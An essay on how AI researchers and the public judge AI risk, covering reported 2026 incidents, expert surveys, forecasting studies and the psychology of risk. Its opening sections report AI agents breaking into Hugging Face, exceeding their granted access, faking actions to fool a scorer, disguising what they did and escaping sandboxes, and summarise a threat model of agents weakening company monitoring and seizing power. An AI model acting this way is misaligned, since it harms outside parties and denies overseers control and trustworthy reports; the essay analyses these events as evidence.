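Cotra calls the break-in a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of cheating was one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July more than a thousand agents cooperated on long projects, put the group's success ahead of their own tasks and tried to disguise what they had done. Cotra expects that within about six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over the development of later systems. If governments and armies came to depend on those systems, the agents could seize power.

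Cotra judges that the incident was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover. There is no way to measure that distance, so the estimate mostly shows how alarmed a well-informed investigator was. The argument also holds only if agents come to want lasting power, and the agents in this incident were trying to pass a test.

The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge gave a calmer assessment in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). He said the models had followed the goal they were given in an unexpected way and had shown no sign of secretly pursuing a different one. Later findings support his point about the goal, but fit less well with his remark that the models had not tried to mislead anyone. Cotra and colleagues found faked actions in about 7% of the transcripts they studied. The agents meant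 to fool the scorer, but the fakes could also have misled a person. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Nolan that recent models cheat, lie and scheme at much higher rates than earlier ones.

A second group of explanations concerns the company more than the models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. A reader of Cotra's account asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on a machine with no connection to anything. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. It also found that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but the company had not monitored these tests.

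Poor containment explains why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried, so their behavior is also a problem. OpenAI accepts that both were problems, but *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticizes the company for still treating the matter as mostly ordinary engineering.

Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies dismiss AI leaders' worries as overblown or self-serving. The companies do have something to gain, because a model that can break into a well-defended firm is obviously powerful. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models' hacking abilities as state-of-the-art and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its own models.

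The break-in at Hugging Face was very unlikely to have been a stunt. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* recounts that Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the attack before anyone knew whose models were responsible. Outside investigators then read the transcripts, and their findings embarrassed OpenAI's management. A company can still use a real accident to advertise, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of its motives.

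### How the summer measures up

The break-in met several of the eight conditions well. Unlike in the intensive-care story, where nobody can agree on the cause, the cause here was unusually clear, since Hugging Face blamed an AI agent from the start and OpenAI confirmed it within a week. The incident also came early enough to be useful, though only barely, if Cotra is right about the next six months.

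Some audiences were more surprised than others. Cotra had expected a few separate escapes and lists five things that turned out to be far worse or stranger than that. People who followed AI safety closely already knew that an early version of Mythos had escaped a sandbox after testers told it to try, which Anthropic disclosed in April. A day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it had also described how another model left its sandbox to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

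The disclosures from July to September made it hard to dismiss the first break-in as one company's bad luck. But each new case also stood out less, and readers could come to see AI break-ins as something that happens from time to time.

The incident's main weakness as a warning was that the public didn't feel its effects. Nobody queued for petrol, lost power or missed a hospital appointment, and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. Backlash was also uneven. Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026), but the head of Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The break-in seems to have worked best as a warning to people who already had a theory of what could go wrong, as the campaigner would have predicted. Polls are a better guide to what everyone else thinks.

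### What the incidents caused

The clearest effect of the Hugging Face hack was OpenAI's first pause. On 18 August, the company announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributes the decision to the hack, which TechSpot reports was one of two developments that OpenAI cited. In its own report a week later, OpenAI gave the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. It paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during training and tests in which they use tools.

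OpenAI still released Astra in early September, despite the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote at about that time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer". The incident therefore changed how OpenAI worked more than what it was trying to build.

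A second pause followed in September. Condon reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved oddly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents reposted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet without being told to. In another, they found keys to Department of Education data but collected only what was already public. OpenAI said that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

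Calls from inside the industry are harder to attribute to the break-in. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The reason given in the statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that companies may be close to automating AI research, although the timing suggests a reaction to the attack.

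Staff at rival companies probably needed more than a week to agree on a joint statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The break-in may still have helped the statement attract signatures and attention. Fortune (2026) later reported more than 1,300 signatories and described many researchers as spooked by the incidents.

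On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's argument, since the heads of competing companies could now express alarm in public without looking foolish to their peers. But Trump complained the next day of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He then insisted that he was not downplaying the risk (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*).

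Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The agreement went further than Forlini (2026) had led readers to expect in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, but it did not include a slowdown. Condon's account does not link the agreement to a particular incident.

Britain's proposal came at the end of November and had other immediate causes. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which people would always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles: AI should do what people want and allow them to step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve the public good. Burnham's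 stated reasons were the prospect of AI that improves itself and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which millions of people in Britain rely on for benefits. Officials suspected that AI tools had enabled the attack, but had not finished investigating.

The summer's incidents may have made such a speech easier to give, and the principle about reporting fits them well. But AI's abilities were also growing quickly over these months. If the July models had stayed in their sandbox, OpenAI would probably not have paused in August, but company leaders and Burnham would still have had reason to worry about AI's growing role in its own development.

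### How a warning can increase deployment

Some people will respond to a dangerous AI incident by wanting more AI, because the incident also shows how powerful it is. In its disclosure of the break-in, OpenAI argued that security teams need capable models to find weaknesses before attackers do. It brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to such models. After the attack on Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, who runs the company, also called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Simon Willison, a programmer, thought the episode was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was hurting software security.

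The argument that defenders need AI is partly right, because attackers will get comparable models either way and defenders who work by hand will be too slow. But it also makes every AI-enabled attack a reason to buy AI, including from the company whose model carried out the attack. Burnham's government both called for human control over AI and set aside another £500 million for testing advanced models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

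Blaming containment for a failure can also increase use. If models behave badly only when testers remove their safeguards, customers have little reason to avoid the finished product. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured could therefore make people more comfortable with ChatGPT, even though the same report made researchers more worried about what happens inside the company.

Fear of a rival has a similar effect. A government that sees an AI break into a well-defended company may conclude that it should slow down, but also that it cannot let another country get ahead. Slowing down alone would not protect it from a rival's AI. In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. After the second pause, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by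 a lot.

Each side can also treat the other's warnings as a trick. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" faced the same difficulty on a smaller scale, acknowledging that no company could realistically slow down alone. Someone in this position can be very alarmed by an incident and still vote, invest or build as before.

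## How AI researchers have read the evidence so far

AI researchers know more about the incidents of 2026 than most people do, but they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, says it is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10–20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses.

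### Why experts who see the same facts stay apart

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe an eight-week debate between eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict world events, ran it in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Participants argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

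The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each group could state the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

Less informed researchers may be different. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI professionals, and about one in ten replied. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. But the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and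 hardly changed their minds, so teaching researchers the arguments might not make them much more worried.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so doubt about AGI doesn't explain the gap either. According to the essay on current attitudes discussed earlier, AGI's arrival will win over experts who dismiss extinction because they think AGI is far off. But these sceptics thought AGI would probably come this century and still put the chance of catastrophe at about one in a thousand. They did expect AGI's effects to take much longer than the worried participants did. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045. AGI's sudden arrival could still surprise the sceptics.

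The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard, while the worried group had in mind the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group put more trust in long theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar probabilities, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group.

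Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe for five of them. Participants gave the first figure in each pair directly, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the second from their other answers.

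| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens / if not | Worried group, if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
| AI causes two disasters with large and rising numbers of deaths | 1.30% / 0.10% | 17% / 23.4% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 1.00% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
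| The American economy grows by more than 4% a year on average | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

Rosenberg and colleagues found that few questions would do more to bring sceptics and worried participants together than whether evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but the sceptics gave it only a 1% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%.

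Worried people and sceptics might picture different events when told that an AI had resisted being shut down. A worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically counts as resistance. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came across a related difficulty in a survey of 25 AI researchers, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). One researcher told them that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

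Disasters would bring the groups' estimates closer together. Two escalating disasters would multiply the sceptics' estimate by 13 but lower the worried group's, perhaps because its members expected governments to react. The second result is fragile, because when participants had only about ten minutes for a similar question, the worried group's median rose to 37% assuming the disasters happened.

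The project also took place just after a real deployment, OpenAI's release of GPT-4. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Learning that people in power were taking the risk seriously mattered more to them than the release of a more capable model. A first deployment of AGI could reassure some experts in the same way, but only if governments acted in response.

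### What the surveys have recorded

Several organisations have surveyed much larger groups of researchers. AI Impacts, a research group, asks authors at leading AI conferences about extinction, and Grace (2022) reported its 2022 results. University College London asked more broadly about benefits and risks (Tech Brew, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study by MIT and the University of Queensland. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel called LEAP and published the panel's overall figures in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

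| Survey | Asked in | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 of about 4,270 authors | Chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%; 10% if the question specified a failure to control AI |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 authors | The same | Median 5% |
| UCL | Summer 2024 | 4,260 researchers | Does AI bring more benefits or more risks? | 54% more benefits, 33% about equal, 9% more risks |
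| MIT and Queensland | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | 21.5% for the highest risk |
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Median 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 |

The two AI Impacts surveys are the easiest to compare, and ChatGPT came out between them. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2060. In the 2023 survey, they moved that date to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed at 5%. The second survey covered more conferences, so the comparison is imperfect, but ChatGPT seems to have changed when researchers expect powerful AI more than how dangerous they think it will be.

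The wording of a survey question can change the answers more than a year of AI progress does. Grace found it odd that respondents rated extinction from a failure to control AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general. No single consistent view could produce both answers. LEAP also had a problem with wording. In comments on its launch, readers pointed out that one question had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would later judge AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, which had treated the answers as ordinary forecasts.

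People who are optimistic about AI often also fear catastrophe. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so UCL's 54% doesn't contradict AI Impacts' 5%.

The MIT figure caused the most confusion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported it in July as a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. A headline in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) presented the probability as a share of respondents, as if one in five experts believed in the danger. The study's definition of catastrophe is broader than either article suggests, since it covers more than $100 billion in financial losses, which could occur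 without anyone dying, as well as more than a million deaths.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on present trends. The risks overlap, so adding the estimates together would not give the overall chance of catastrophe. The experts answered before any of the 2026 incidents, but readers who saw the figure a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to the attack.

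LEAP's 0.3% can be consistent with MIT's 21.5% for the same period because the LEAP panel was asked about a far worse event, the death of 10% of humanity. That is about 800 million people, 800 times MIT's threshold for deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the panel's forecasts for a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters therefore generally expect serious harm from AI and disagree mainly about whether it could become much larger.

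The panel also estimated how much the arrival of AGI should change expert opinion. In its "rapid progress" scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which is more than AGI requires. The median expert gives a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 in this scenario, compared with 1% if progress is slow. An expert who shares the panel's overall estimate of 2% should therefore raise it about two and a half times if such a system arrives. The forecasters' main reason was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the scenario described only how capable the AI would be, and experts who had also watched it work safely for a year would have some reason to lower their estimate again.

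LEAP is designed to follow the same people over time, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time LEAP repeated an earlier question. That report came out on 2 June, and the panel finished its forecasts of catastrophe on 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither the report nor the forecasts can therefore show how the summer's events affected expert opinion.

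In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a later survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure cannot be compared with an estimated probability, because people who think the risk is low might still support a slowdown. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project considered even a 1% risk high, and someone with that view might well do so. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a few more months of testing with people who want the work to end.

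### What changed individual minds

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several researchers at the leading companies then issued their own warnings.

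Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", in an interview described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

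These numbers do not show that anyone changed their mind, because a researcher who had privately put the risk at 10% for years would have sounded the same in September as one who had just reached that figure. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press but express fear in private. If so, some of the concern the public heard that month was old, and people had become willing to voice it.

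Paul Christiano's statement reads more like a real change of view. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, and he joined its board on 9 September. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that he worries about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement before alignment is more robust. He is mainly concerned with what AI can do and how soon, rather than with how a particular model behaved.

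Many others gave AI's capabilities as their reason. The signatories' comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by company employees, are mostly about the speed of progress. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that she was surprised every few months even though she constantly updated her predictions. Dawn Song pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of its progress in mathematics.

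Forecasters had good reason to revise their timelines. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated it.

This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but it is less informative about their judgement of extinction risk. A good forecaster can underestimate the pace of AI progress and still be right that killing everyone is hard. The Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament also covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate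 on the 38 tournament questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

Misbehaviour mattered more to people who had seen it closely. Cotra's alarm came from reading what the agents did at Hugging Face. The employees whose doubts Mills reported for Axios on 24 November had similar reasons, since some described deceptive behaviour by internal models. These employees are among the few people who have worked with systems more advanced than the public ones, so their doubts are probably the best available hint of how researchers would react to an AGI that a company used only internally.

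Researchers worry about AI for different reasons, which affects what could reassure them. Better behaviour, such as Mythos 5.2's improved sandbox results, should reassure those who became worried because models broke rules, at least if the improvement isn't just a response to being tested. It should do much less to reassure those worried about self-improvement, because even a well-behaved model brings that danger closer if it speeds up AI research. A successful first deployment of AGI could therefore make some researchers less worried and others more worried.

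### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-known alternative reading in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, because both changed the world over decades while people remained in charge of them. They distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products and its spread through the economy. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. On this view, even a very capable model would take a long time to transform hospitals, courts and power grids, and people would find many of its faults in the meantime.

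They also expect ordinary engineering to keep AI under control. Companies can limit a system's access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other software and with untrustworthy employees. An AI with a catastrophic flaw would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it real power, and the flaw would probably show up in those jobs.

The obvious objection is the treacherous turn, since a deceptive AI would pass these trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that scenario as speculative. The Hugging Face break-in raises a more practical problem, because the agents took access to the company's servers that nobody had given them. Supporters of the normal-technology view could reply that OpenAI had left out the usual precautions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's calmer assessment and OpenAI's postmortem are both consistent with treating the event as a security failure in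 which the intruders were AI agents.

Other evidence also supports a less dramatic interpretation. Scribner notes that the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. UCL's team asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, and RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most named everyday harms. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. They also criticize surveys that ask for a probability of extinction. An open question shows which danger comes to mind first, but not whether people believe in others as well. UCL's team also asked its question in the summer of 2024, when AI agents could do far less.

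Some sceptics focus on why researchers believe AI could cause human extinction. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has spent years building and researching AI, traces September's warnings to ideologies common in the technology industry. A shared ideology could well lead colleagues to interpret ambiguous events in the same way, but this does not show whether their interpretation is wrong. The same argument would also apply to sceptics who share a faith in gradual progress.

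The incidents have done little to settle the dispute because both sides expected incidents of some kind. Anyone who sees AI as a normal technology would predict accidents, careless companies and late precautions, and so would most people who fear an AI takeover.

An early AGI would be a better test. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor were much less confident than their co-authors that it would come soon. If it did, they would have reason to give up the comparison with electricity.

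### Who answers, who leaves and who speaks

All these results depend on who chose to take part. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors in 2023, and 2,778 replied. If half of those who replied gave extinction at least a 5% chance, that half is only about 7% of the people invited. If everyone who did not reply agreed with them, the share would be 93%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but it cannot be determined from the replies alone.

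Some researchers declined to take part because of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, refused, and that another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. The article argues that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Surveys of this kind will overstate concern if people who dislike the question tend to refuse it, or if researchers who never think about extinction tend to ignore the invitation.

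Results from hand-picked panels depend even more on who is chosen. At an effective altruism event in February 2026, the 59 people who agreed to share their poll answers gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Effective altruists have long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, so a high estimate is unsurprising. The 2023 project chose its participants because they disagreed. Its sceptics had all put extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament, and its funder, which also supports work on AI risk, recommended many of the worried participants. Its results can show why such people disagree but not how common either view is.

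Resignations can lower the share of worried researchers at a company even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think it is reckless, and ten of those 20 resign and give interviews about their concerns. The share of remaining researchers who think it is reckless falls to 11%, but the company looks more alarming to outsiders. The resignations of Coxon and Rosie Campbell fit this pattern. Campbell, a policy researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 after finding it harder to influence the technology's direction.

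Staying at an AI laboratory is poor evidence that a researcher thinks its work is safe, because researchers have reasons to stay and to keep quiet. In video interviews described in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, current and former employees said that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. A researcher who leaves alone also gives up a job and probably slows nothing down. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to walk out only once enough colleagues have made the same promise.

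Other pressures make concern look greater than it is. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected the video interviews, and people with nothing to warn about had little reason to volunteer. The researchers who appeared insisted that their fears were sincere. Companies can also benefit from warnings. Anthropic planned to tell potential investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A warning is more convincing when the speaker loses something by making it, as Coxon did, than when it appears in a prospectus.

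Researchers also learn from one another, so a series of warnings may reflect less evidence than it seems to. In the 2023 project, a change of mind among respected alignment researchers would have changed the worried group's views more than any disaster in the table. That is sensible if each of those researchers has learned something new, but several of the September warnings followed Coxon's within days. If one researcher becomes more worried because of a colleague, and a third because of both, the public may count three independent opinions even though all three rest on the same facts.

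## How people judge a technology once they live with it

Most people will judge an AGI as they have judged other new technologies, by using it, talking about it and following the news, not by reading transcripts of what it did. Psychologists have studied how people form such judgements, and polls on nuclear power, genetically modified food and driverless cars show how these judgements change over time.

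### Learning the odds from use

People who use a technology tend to give its rare failures too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a series of gambling problems. Half read the odds. The others pressed two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, then chose one to play for real money.

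In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. All the differences were in the direction expected if people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

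Students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds suggest. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent results also influenced their choices more than earlier ones, which makes rare events easier to forget.

Critics have argued that people underweight rare events mostly because they have experienced only a small sample of outcomes. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that the effect is larger than sampling error can explain. Accurate statistics should correct the mistake if the critics are right, but otherwise people might stay too relaxed even after seeing them.

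Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination as an example. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A doctor who knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure may worry less. Regular users of an AGI would be in the doctor's position, and people who only read about it would be in the parents'. If a company first used an AGI internally, almost everyone else would only read about it.

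Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, and each of a million users gives it 200 tasks a year. About 82% of the users would see no serious mistake all year. The other 18%, about 180,000 people, would see at least one, and some of their accounts would reach the news. The same failure rate could therefore reassure most users while news of the mistakes alarms people who have never used the system.

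### Near misses that look like successes

People can also feel safer after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss felt safer and made riskier choices than people who did not, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

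*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) describes the same problem among people who had come through earlier storms unharmed. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen conclude that the system is resilient. The effect reverses when they see it as a disaster that almost happened, because they then conclude that the system is vulnerable.

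In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released some radioactive gas, but the harm to health was too small to measure. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, some Americans were reassured that the emergency systems had worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Which view they took depended on what they already thought of nuclear power.

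Judgements of safety hardly changed. A week after the accident, 67% of Americans called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. Support for building more plants changed much more. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by only 1 point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, shrank again when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980.

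Another poll found a larger rise in opposition to nuclear power, but most of that rise probably came before the Three Mile Island accident. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears Chernobyl* reports that opposition to a nuclear plant in people's own area rose from 45% in 1976 to 60% in April 1979. But Resources for the Future points out that another pollster had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and a repeat of that question just after the accident found virtually no change. A comparison of attitudes to AI before and after a first deployment could overstate the deployment's effect in the same way if the earlier poll were several years old.

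### Benefits that make risks seem smaller

People who like a technology tend to think it is both useful and safe. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies. Students generally gave lower risk ratings to things they rated as more beneficial. The link was somewhat stronger among students who had only about five seconds for each answer, which suggests they relied on an overall feeling.

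In a second experiment, just over 200 American students rated three technologies before and after reading a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating for it from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage was only about safety. Passages about high benefits also tended to lower the risk ratings.

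The passages changed the rating they were meant to change only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. A useful AGI would therefore probably seem safer to many people, but not to all.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is an example of a benefit changing how people see a technology. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought such techniques went against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978. In a poll that year, more than half of Americans said they would use IVF if they were married and could not otherwise have children. The two polls' questions differ too much to measure the change, but IVF later became a routine treatment.

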